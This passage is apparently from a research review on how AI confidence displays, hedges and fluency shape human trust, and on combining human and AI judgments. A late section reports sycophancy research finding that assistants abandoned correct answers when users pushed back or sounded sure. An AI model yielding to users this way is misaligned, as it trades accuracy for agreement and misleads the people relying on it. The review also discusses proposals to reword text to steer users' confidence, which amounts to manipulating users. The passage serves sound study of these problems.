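To find out how people judge such messages, the researchers showed 210 adults in Britain recorded exchanges between human Helpers and GPT-4.1, a model made by OpenAI. For each move, participants rated how likely it was to be correct and how confident the AI sounded. They then chose to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The moves were the same for everyone, but the researchers changed what participants could read or see:

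| What participants got | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus hedges triggered by the AI's own uncertainty | 57 | 60% | 50% |
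| The original message and a view of the board | 83 | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants' ratings distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50). On average, participants gave a move a 78% chance of being correct, but only about 36% of the moves were correct.

An exact description of the AI's move reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, although the AI sounded just as confident. Someone who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the AI placed a blue one can spot the mistake without a hedge. Similarly, Omar's reasons are more useful than his "definitely" for spotting a mistake.

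Hedges on wrong moves reduced acceptance of those moves by another 21 points, though the evidence for this further drop is borderline (p = 0.049). Participants who read these messages did about as well as those who could see the board. The researchers could place the hedges so well only because, unlike any real assistant, they knew which moves were wrong.

The hedges also affected how participants responded to unhedged messages. The researchers had left about half of the wrong moves unhedged, and participants accepted 37% of those, compared with 51% when nothing was hedged, even though the wording of those messages was the same. Perhaps the occasional hedge prompted people to compare every description with the instruction more carefully.

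### Hedges from the AI's own uncertainty

A real assistant would have to use its own uncertainty to decide when to hedge. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how probable each piece was and added a hedge when it spread the probability across many pieces.

These hedges made the AI sound as unsure as the well-placed ones did, but they helped much less. Participants accepted 60% of correct moves and 50% of wrong ones. When the AI hedged on a correct move, acceptance fell to 49%, compared with 87% when the same moves came with only a description. When the AI made a mistake without hedging, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, as if people took the missing hedge as reassurance.

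Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges triggered by the AI's own uncertainty can do more harm than good. That is a reasonable warning, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because none of the losses compared with a plain description was clearly larger than chance. There is much stronger evidence that these hedges did worse than well-placed ones. The gap between how often people accepted right moves and wrong moves was 27 percentage points smaller with the hedges triggered by the AI's uncertainty than with the well-placed ones.

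The value of a set of hedges also depends on how often the AI is right. With 36% of moves correct, the acceptance rates imply good decisions on 42% of moves with the original messages, 56% with descriptions, 67% with well-placed hedges and 54% with the AI's own hedges. Rejecting every move would have given 64%. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted moves at the same rates, the original messages would lead to good decisions on 68% of moves and the AI's own hedges to 58%. Accepting every move would then be best, at 80%. Extra suspicion therefore looks useful in an experiment with a poor AI and harmful in one with a good AI, even if people are equally able to spot mistakes in both.

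Rejecting a correct move does little harm here if the Helper only asks a question, so a calculation that counts every rejection as a mistake penalizes caution somewhat too heavily.

### Why the AI's uncertainty was a poor guide

The researchers also compared GPT-4.1's confidence with its accuracy in 554 moves, 53% of which were correct. The token probabilities for the piece it chose averaged 97%. When the researchers instead asked it to distribute its confidence across the pieces, its confidence in the chosen piece averaged 55%, and the expected calibration error fell from 44 to 15 points.

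Asking the AI for its beliefs corrected its general overconfidence but made it hardly better at recognising which moves were wrong. The AUC was 0.64 for the token probabilities and 0.65 for the stated beliefs. On the harder set of moves from which the participants' examples came, the AUC of the stated beliefs was 0.50. About 69% of the hedges triggered by the AI's uncertainty were on wrong moves, but hedging at random would have given about 64%, the share of moves that were wrong.

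Two further tests help explain the problem. In the first, the researchers rewrote the Helpers' instructions to be more or less specific and gave them to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. As the instructions became vaguer, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' stated beliefs spread across more pieces, as they should. In the second, the researchers kept the instructions the same but added pieces that resembled the right one. The error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty barely changed.

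The models tended to move probability from the right piece to a lookalike instead of dividing it between the two. When the pieces appeared as images, the most probable piece changed on 38% of turns, and in 79% of those cases it changed to a lookalike. These errors resemble those of a person who confuses two similar items without noticing and so has no doubts to express.

The models could also have asked which piece the Helper meant. GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question on only 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6% and GPT-5 on 17%. GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where the original AI had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of those where it had chosen correctly. Its questions usually named the piece that was causing confusion, which is more useful to a partner than "I'm not sure".

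### When the confidence display is wrong

Many systems show confidence separately from the answer, as a label or percentage. This isolates the effect of stated confidence from the effect of phrasing, but readers still have to interpret the label or percentage.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, tested what happens when such labels are wrong. Its 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and the researchers scripted half of its answers to be correct.

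They called a label calibrated if the AI was highly confident and right, or slightly confident and wrong, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Their definition is closer to what this report calls discrimination than to what it calls calibration. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from their first answer to their final one with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points with miscalibrated labels.

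Misleading labels caused both kinds of error. The researchers' index of abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one was 0.46 when the AI was highly confident and 0.14 when it was only slightly confident. Their index of keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence. A value above 1 on this second index means that people rejected the AI's good advice more often than they accepted it, so a correct answer presented with low confidence can be of little help.

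Eight of the labels were calibrated in this sense, seven were miscalibrated, and the other five expressed medium confidence. Together, the high and low labels were almost useless as a guide to accuracy, but participants followed them anyway. They also rated the AI's help as more useful when the AI sounded highly confident (2.48 out of 4) than when it sounded only slightly confident (1.87). Their ratings differed much less between calibrated and miscalibrated labels (2.21 against 2.09), so user satisfaction would be a poor measure of whether an assistant's confidence is calibrated.

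Everyone saw the same advice and the same label on a given puzzle, so some of the difference between 20 points and 2 may come from the puzzles themselves.

### A label on one screenshot

Confidence displays had much smaller effects in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with no indicator or with one of five "factuality indicators". These included a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), and source icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree".

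The researchers assigned each answer high or low confidence regardless of whether it was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. The displayed confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust rose by about half a point if it was and fell by 1.4 points if it wasn't. The type of indicator no longer mattered, which makes sense because people no longer needed it to estimate whether the answer was right. But a chatbot that marked its wrong answer as doubtful would deserve more trust next time than one that marked it as certain.

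People may have noticed this. Trust fell more after high-confidence displays than after low-confidence ones (0.57 against 0.41 points, averaged over right and wrong answers), and the pattern depended on whether the answer was correct. This pattern resembles the penalty that Pozzi and Mazzarella found for confident witnesses. But trust had started higher when the chatbot claimed high confidence, so it had further to fall.

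Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users and found that they disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source it cited. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A number is more precise than "probably", which could mean 60% or 80%, but readers can still disagree about what the number refers to.

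In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, searching online and reading the AI's sources were among the most common ways of checking an answer. Asking the AI about its confidence was among the least common. Sources are useful if people open them, because they can then check the claim without judging anyone's confidence.

### Learning an AI's scale from feedback

A person who uses an AI repeatedly might learn to correct for its exaggerations, as Dana might learn that Omar's "definitely" means about 70%. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence in that choice, and judged whether the choice was right. They then learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

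The AI was right half the time in every group, but the researchers varied how its stated confidence related to its accuracy. In the reversed group, it was right more often when its stated confidence was low.

| The AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
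| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, and ended up as accurate as those with a standard AI. The reversed scale was much harder, and 44% of participants in that group were still at or below 60% accuracy late in the experiment, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the person's belief that the AI is right, v:

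log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The logarithms turn probabilities into log odds, where 0 means 50%. The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to changes in the AI's confidence. After each trial, the person compares their belief that the AI was right with what happened and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the error. When the AI is wrong, Dana makes a large correction if she had given it a 90% chance of being right, and a small one if she had given it only a 20% chance.

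At the start, the typical participant had a b of about 0.6 and a w of about 0.7, and so judged the AI about 70% likely to be right when it claimed 60% confidence. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. The participant now judged the AI only 32% likely to be right when it claimed 60% confidence, and 88% likely when it claimed 80%. The fall in b shows that people had become more suspicious of the AI in general, and the rise in w shows that they had become more responsive to differences in its confidence. Someone who had only become more suspicious would have marked down every claim by the same amount in log odds and missed much of the benefit.

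With the reversed AI, w became negative for successful learners, so higher confidence made them expect an error. For the others, w ended up near zero. They had stopped taking high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but never learned that it meant the AI was likely wrong.

The task made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and someone who knew the scale could have been 97% accurate. The ordinary wording of the models that Tao and colleagues tested was far less informative. Participants also saw numbers, which are easy to order, whereas Liu and Cohan found little consistency in how models choose between hedges.

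The results still weaken the argument that only the developer can correct a miscalibrated AI. People who get quick feedback can adjust to an assistant that reliably says 90% when it should say 70%, but feedback can't make up for an assistant that says 90% about everything.

### Speed, fluency and a friendly manner

Some features of a message, such as the longer explanations in Steyvers's experiments, affect people's impressions even though they were never meant to express confidence. A colleague who can write three clear paragraphs about catering numbers has probably thought about them, because writing clearly takes effort. A language model can produce such paragraphs in seconds whether its answer is right or wrong, so length and fluency are much weaker evidence of knowledge when they come from a model.

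Speed is harder to interpret because people draw different conclusions from it. Colombatto and Fleming's participants thought fast choices were more confident, whether a person or a robot made them. Tan's participants thought a chatbot's fastest replies were less thoughtful. In Yan's team chats, people were more likely to suspect a teammate was an AI when it replied quickly. Dana could therefore take a fast "120" as a sign of confidence, a sign of carelessness or a sign that an AI wrote it, depending on what she is trying to work out.

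Yan and colleagues found that the cues people relied on had little to do with who was human. Participants who suspected an AI often explained their guess by mentioning speed, repetition or a scripted manner. A more conversational style made people less likely to suspect an AI. But together, the measured features of the chats explained very little of the variation in people's guesses, which were barely better than chance.

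A friendly manner did affect trust. The researchers instructed some AI agents to be supportive and others to be contrarian. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their trust in the supportive agents at 5.57, in human teammates at 5.47, and in the contrarian agents at 4.87. The contrarian agents also disagreed more, so the difference isn't purely an effect of tone. The ratings also don't show whose suggestions were better, since people may trust a teammate who objects to a bad plan less than one who praises it, even though the objection helps the team more.

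### Months of use instead of minutes

In most of these experiments, people met an unfamiliar AI once, for a few minutes, with little at stake. Li and Steyvers paid a bonus of one cent per correct judgement, and the median participant finished in nine minutes. Warren's participants judged a single screenshot. In the puzzle study, people could choose to ask the AI for an explanation but received none, because the exchange had already taken place. This leaves out answers to follow-up questions, which are a large part of what makes a chat useful. Dana, for example, can ask her assistant how it arrived at 120, and its reply may change her mind far more than the hedge did.

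Dana also usually gets much less feedback than Li and Steyvers's participants, who learned after every trial whether the AI was right, whatever they had decided. If she dismisses a hedged answer and does something else, she may never find out whether it was right. Suppose her assistant's hedged answers are right 70% of the time, but an early error convinces her that they are worthless. She stops using them and gets no further evidence about them, so her mistaken belief can last indefinitely. She would still get feedback on the confident answers she follows, so she could keep learning about those.

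A developer can also replace the model between lunch orders while she is still learning, and the new version may use "probably" for answers that the old one stated flatly. None of these experiments tested how quickly people notice such a change, or whether they apply what they learned from the old version to the new one. Someone who has spent months discounting an overconfident assistant could keep discounting its well-calibrated replacement.

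Several of the experiments also gave people little basis for their own opinion. Participants could not judge Li and Steyvers's dots for themselves, because there was no difference to find, and few of Warren's participants probably knew the right dose of the blood pressure drug. Dana, however, has seen last year's attendance list and has a number in mind, so she also has to decide how much to trust her own estimate.

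## Studies of human and AI confidence combined in one decision

A program can do that weighing for Dana. It can record her answer and the assistant's, along with how confident each is, and calculate which answer is more likely to be right. In the main tests of such programs, people answered questions with known answers and gave their confidence with a button or a slider, so the programs didn't have to infer it from a conversation.

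### Two answers, two levels of confidence

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and click low, medium or high to rate their confidence. Image-recognition programs sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category. The people and programs worked separately, and a computer combined their answers afterwards.

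The combining model assumes that each judge has a hidden score for every category, which tends to be higher for the right one. People usually pick the category with the highest score and report more confidence the higher that score is. The model uses photographs with known answers to estimate how well each judge's scores pick out the right category and how closely the two judges' scores rise and fall together. For a new photograph, it calculates the probability of each category from the judges' answers and confidence.

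On the most distorted photographs, the combined answers were right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the human confidence ratings, 70.1% without the programs' probabilities, and 67.4% without either. The human ratings added one percentage point when the programs' probabilities were available and almost three when they weren't, a modest gain that required only one extra click per photograph.

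Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this model with logistic regression, the technique that also turns word counts into a probability. For a question with two options, A and B, the formula is

P(A is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁h + w₂m

Here h is the person's confidence, positive if they chose A and negative if they chose B, and m is the machine's confidence, signed the same way. The program learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from past questions, so a judge whose confidence is a poor predictor of accuracy gets a small weight. The constant b corrects for any overall bias towards one option. If s is positive, the program chooses A.

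The researchers tested the formula on 171 neuroscientists, who saw two versions of a study's abstract and had to pick the one with the real results. Three Llama 2 language models did the same task, and the researchers measured each model's confidence by how much more predictable one version was to it than the other. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human improved every team of models. Adding a human to a model also helped more than adding another model. When the researchers combined only the choices, without the confidence, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one.

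Dropping confidence made no detectable difference to how well teams with a human performed on Steyvers's photographs. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because a gain of about a point could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of a few dozen team averages.

### Handing over the hard questions

A simpler system lets the AI answer when it is confident and passes the other questions to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tests this on factuality ratings. People took over the 280 items on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The majority vote of the human raters was right on 71.3% of those items, while the AI was right on 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

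The gain almost disappeared when Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried the approach on a wider mix of questions, including expert science, long documents and deception detection (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly alone and 69.3% with help from people. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect system for choosing between them would have reached about 78%. The actual system fell far short of that because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

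Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. They didn't become clearly better at catching the AI's mistakes. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and there are probably even fewer questions on which an untrained person can help a stronger one.

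When people combine an AI's advice with their own judgment themselves, seeing the AI's confidence can help or hurt. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, showed 135 people advice from one of three image classifiers. Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. The worst classifier was also the most poorly calibrated, so the experiment can't separate the effects of low accuracy and misleading confidence.

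### Dana against the assistant

Suppose Dana thinks the caterer's deadline is today, the assistant's answer is tomorrow, and the two were equally likely beforehand. In a 2024 preprint, Yáñez and colleagues report that the neuroscientists were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high. Assume that Dana's ratings are as informative as theirs, and that the assistant is right 75% of the time at its current level of confidence. Adding terms inside the formula amounts to multiplying odds, so if the two make independent errors, the calculation is short:

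1. Dana rates her confidence as high. The odds that she is right are 82/18, or about 4.5.
2. The odds that the assistant is right are 75/25, or 3.
3. They disagree, so the program divides 4.5 by 3. The result, 1.5, means a 60% chance that the deadline is today, and the program goes with Dana.

If she had rated her confidence as moderate, her odds would have been 2. Dividing by 3 gives odds of 2/3, or a 40% chance of today, so the program would have gone with the assistant.

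Suppose the company replaces the slider with a language classifier that estimates Dana's confidence from her messages. She is highly confident but types "I think it's today" to avoid sounding bossy, and the classifier labels her moderately confident. The program then chooses tomorrow, which has a 40% chance of being right, 20 percentage points lower than if the classifier had labelled her correctly. If the classifier mislabelled 29% of her highly confident messages, which was the overall error rate of Greenspan's classifier on witness statements, accuracy on decisions like this one would fall by about 6 points on average.

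The opposite mistake is equally harmful. If Dana is only moderately confident but types "definitely", the program will follow her when it should follow the assistant. But if the assistant were right 90% of the time, its odds would be 9, and the program would follow it whether Dana's confidence was high or moderate. A misreading changes the decision only when Dana and the assistant are about equally likely to be right, which is also when knowing her confidence is most useful.

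Researchers have used expressed confidence to weight answers in a simpler setting, with a language model in place of Dana. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 16 times. Each answer counted as three votes if the model called itself "very confident", two if "moderately confident" and one if "uncertain". This weighting was more accurate than counting the answers equally, but weighting by a score from 0 to 10 worked best. The model had to choose one of the three set phrases, so the researchers didn't have to interpret an "I think" in the middle of a sentence.

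### When agreement counts twice

The calculation also assumes that Dana and the assistant make their mistakes independently. If both answer "today", the program multiplies 4.5 by 3, which gives a 93% chance that "today" is correct. But if Dana had no view of her own and adopted the assistant's answer along with its confident tone, there is only one opinion, and the chance that "today" is correct is still 75%.

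Errors can overlap even when nobody copies, and the overlap makes averaging estimates less helpful. Suppose Dana's and the assistant's estimates are each typically off by 40 lunches. Their average is typically off by 28 if the errors are independent, by 35 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and by 40 if they are identical.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's hidden scores and an image program's, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two programs. Mixed pairs did well because of this lower correlation. But language models learn from human writing, so they may share more of people's mistakes than image programs do. Byun and Wilder (2026) found in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that people's and models' errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social science data. Telling a model to look for factors that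 others may have missed reduced the overlap but didn't consistently remove it.

Byun and Wilder also worked out when someone who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is can be certain of gaining from it. If the person's and the AI's errors don't overlap, it is enough to know that the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth. The person can then safely add a small share of whatever in the AI's prediction their own judgement doesn't already account for. If the errors do overlap, a gain is guaranteed only when

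γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's judgements that is noise)

Both γ and δ are covariances, which measure how far two quantities move together. γ is the largest covariance the person thinks possible between their own errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest they think possible between the AI's predictions and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and noise makes up 30% of the variation in Dana's judgements, γ must be below 0.15. If she is a better judge and noise makes up only 10%, γ must be below 0.05. Better judges therefore need an AI whose errors are more independent of their own. These limits apply only when the person wants a guarantee that the AI will help. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them.

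### How AI confidence spreads to users

One safeguard is to record Dana's answer and confidence before she sees the assistant's. This keeps her answer to the current question independent of its advice, but earlier questions may already have changed her confidence.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence also averaged 80%. When working with the AI, participants marked their own answer and confidence on a slider before seeing the AI's answer.

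Participants' average confidence still moved towards the AI's. In the last stage, without the AI, it remained closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Immediate feedback on who was right weakened the effect. The effect did not clearly depend on whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or made it while people watched.

People's accuracy didn't change, and they were right only 64% of the time. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. At first, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). This correlation was no longer detectable in the later stages, so a program would have less information for deciding whose confidence to give weight to.

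Every participant worked with the AI, so the experiment can't show how much people's confidence would have changed with practice alone. Some people's confidence fell towards the AI's and other people's rose towards it, which is evidence against a general rise in confidence. But very high and very low averages also tend to become less extreme when people repeat a task, so some of this change could have happened without the AI.

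Larger changes appeared when people could see the AI's answer before giving their own. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the language model they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, 812 people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and some of them gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

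| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

People's average confidence was close to their accuracy when they had no AI and no money at stake, but more than 60 points too high when they had the AI. When money was at stake, people consulted the AI slightly less often and answered more accurately, but their confidence with the AI available barely changed. In another of the experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and with no money at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

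The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show the usual effect of AI advice. Some rise in confidence is also reasonable, because an answer from a source that is usually right should make people surer. But people had almost stopped saying "I don't know", so a program that combined their answers with the AI's would lose a useful signal for when to give a person no weight.

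GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were also unreliable at finding "I don't know" in free text, so Marcoccia and colleagues gave up their plan to use the models to check typed answers they had sorted by hand. They had counted a tentative "green?" as an answer and a blank as a refusal.

People can overrate their own performance even when AI helps them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems from a law school admission test. In one experiment, people using a language model scored about 3 points above a standard baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

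In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) found that people can become overconfident or underconfident depending on what they hand over. Their participants made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of support. Those who handed over only the judgement became overconfident, while those who handed over both remembering the information and judging it became underconfident. People without support were the best calibrated. Marking down the confidence of everyone who uses AI would therefore suit the first kind of tool but make the error worse with the second.

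Recording Dana's view first is still worthwhile because it preserves an answer that the assistant hasn't influenced and gives her a moment to notice that she doesn't know. But the program shouldn't treat her ratings as a fixed scale. If she is right 80% of the time when she says "80%" in January, but only 65% of the time after months with a confident assistant, weights learned in January will give her answers too much influence. The company would have to keep checking her answers against the outcomes and updating the weights. Showing her the results might also slow the drift, as feedback did in Li's experiment.

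### Systems that adjust the user's confidence

Some researchers want software to change a user's confidence as well as measure it. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people predicted share prices from short summaries of company calls, marked their confidence on a slider and then saw an AI's prediction. When the AI's prediction differed from theirs, people with low confidence switched to it 42% of the time, and people with high confidence 23%.

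The idea is to lower people's confidence when the AI is right and raise it when the AI is wrong. The researchers estimate that this could improve team performance by nearly 50%, but this is an upper bound because it assumes perfect control over people's confidence. It also assumes that changing someone's confidence would change their behaviour as much as the existing difference between confident and unconfident decisions suggests. The figure is based on relative changes in how often people accept advice, so it doesn't mean that 50% more decisions would be right. The method also requires detecting when the AI is wrong, and a system that could do that could correct the AI directly.

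The researchers also trained programs to predict whether a person's confidence would be high or low, and the predictions were right about 67% of the time. The programs used personal traits and the text of the summary, but nothing the person had written. Because confidence was related to how positive or negative a summary sounded, the researchers suggest that rewording the text could change people's confidence.

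Adapting the AI to each user has not yet shown a clear advantage. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) first asked 128 people to make 20 income predictions each and classed 91% of the people as overconfident. In a second experiment with 159 people, some got no AI help, some got AI advice after giving their own answer, and some got a form of AI help chosen to suit their calibration. Both kinds of help improved accuracy, but only the advice given after people answered improved calibration. That improvement came from people copying the AI's answers and confidence, not from judging its advice more critically. Telling people they were overconfident didn't improve their later decisions without AI.

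### Assistants that give way to users who sound sure

In a conversation, the user also influences the AI. Suppose Dana writes, "It's definitely today, isn't it?", and the assistant agrees. If it would have answered "tomorrow" to a neutral question, its agreement only reflects her confidence. A program that multiplied their odds would again put the chance that she is right at 93%, when it is really 82%.

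Sycophancy is when an assistant tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that the assistants of the time often gave up correct answers when a user merely questioned them. The assistants also became less accurate when a user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user added that they were really not sure. This leaves open how much difference a user's confident tone makes.

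To isolate the effect of tone, researchers can give an assistant the same suggestion once with "I think it might be" and once with "it's definitely", and compare how often it switches to the user's answer. They need to test right suggestions as well as wrong ones, because switching is sycophantic only when it isn't justified by how often users are right. For example, if users are right 82% of the time when they sound sure and 67% when they don't, an assistant that is right 75% of the time should switch only when the user sounds sure. An assistant that is right 95% of the time should keep its own answer in both cases.

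None of the experiments on combining answers or on the spread of confidence would have detected this, because their AI's answers didn't depend on how sure the person sounded. In an ordinary chat, Dana can reduce the problem by asking "When is the deadline?" before she mentions her own view. Recording both answers separately helps keep each independent of the other.

### Consent and unequal treatment

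When Dana reports her confidence on a slider, she knows what information she is giving. A language classifier can estimate her confidence from any message, including one she meant only for Omar, and she can't consent to a score she doesn't know about. But once people know that sounding sure gives their answers more weight, they have a reason to type "definitely" more often, and a classifier trained on their earlier messages will start to overestimate their confidence. Keeping the scoring secret would make the estimates more reliable, but people couldn't consent to it. Asking for a number avoids secret scoring, and the quadratic scoring rule can discourage exaggeration.

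Scoring confidence by tone can also treat equally accurate people differently. Suppose Omar and Priya are both right 82% of the time when they feel highly confident, but Omar writes "definitely" and Priya, out of politeness, writes "I think". When either of them disagrees with an assistant that is right 75% of the time, the program follows Omar and overrules Priya. It will be right in 60% of Omar's disagreements with the assistant and 40% of Priya's. Junior staff and people writing in a second language could lose influence in the same way.

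Sycophancy would have a different effect. An assistant that yields to a confident tone would correct Omar's mistakes less often than Priya's, so he would get more agreement but worse information than she would.

A more direct objection to predicting confidence from personal traits is that two people could get different scores before either had typed anything. This could happen in a system like the programs that Takayanagi and colleagues trained, which used demographic information.

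The program would be fairer if it learned what "I think" means when Priya writes it, but the company would have to keep a record of her messages and mistakes, which a manager might later want for her appraisal. The company could use these records only for the tool, let her see and contest her score, and delete old entries. It should also check how often the program overrules each person's correct answers. If the program overrules 5% of Omar's correct answers and 30% of Priya's, it is penalizing her for how she writes.
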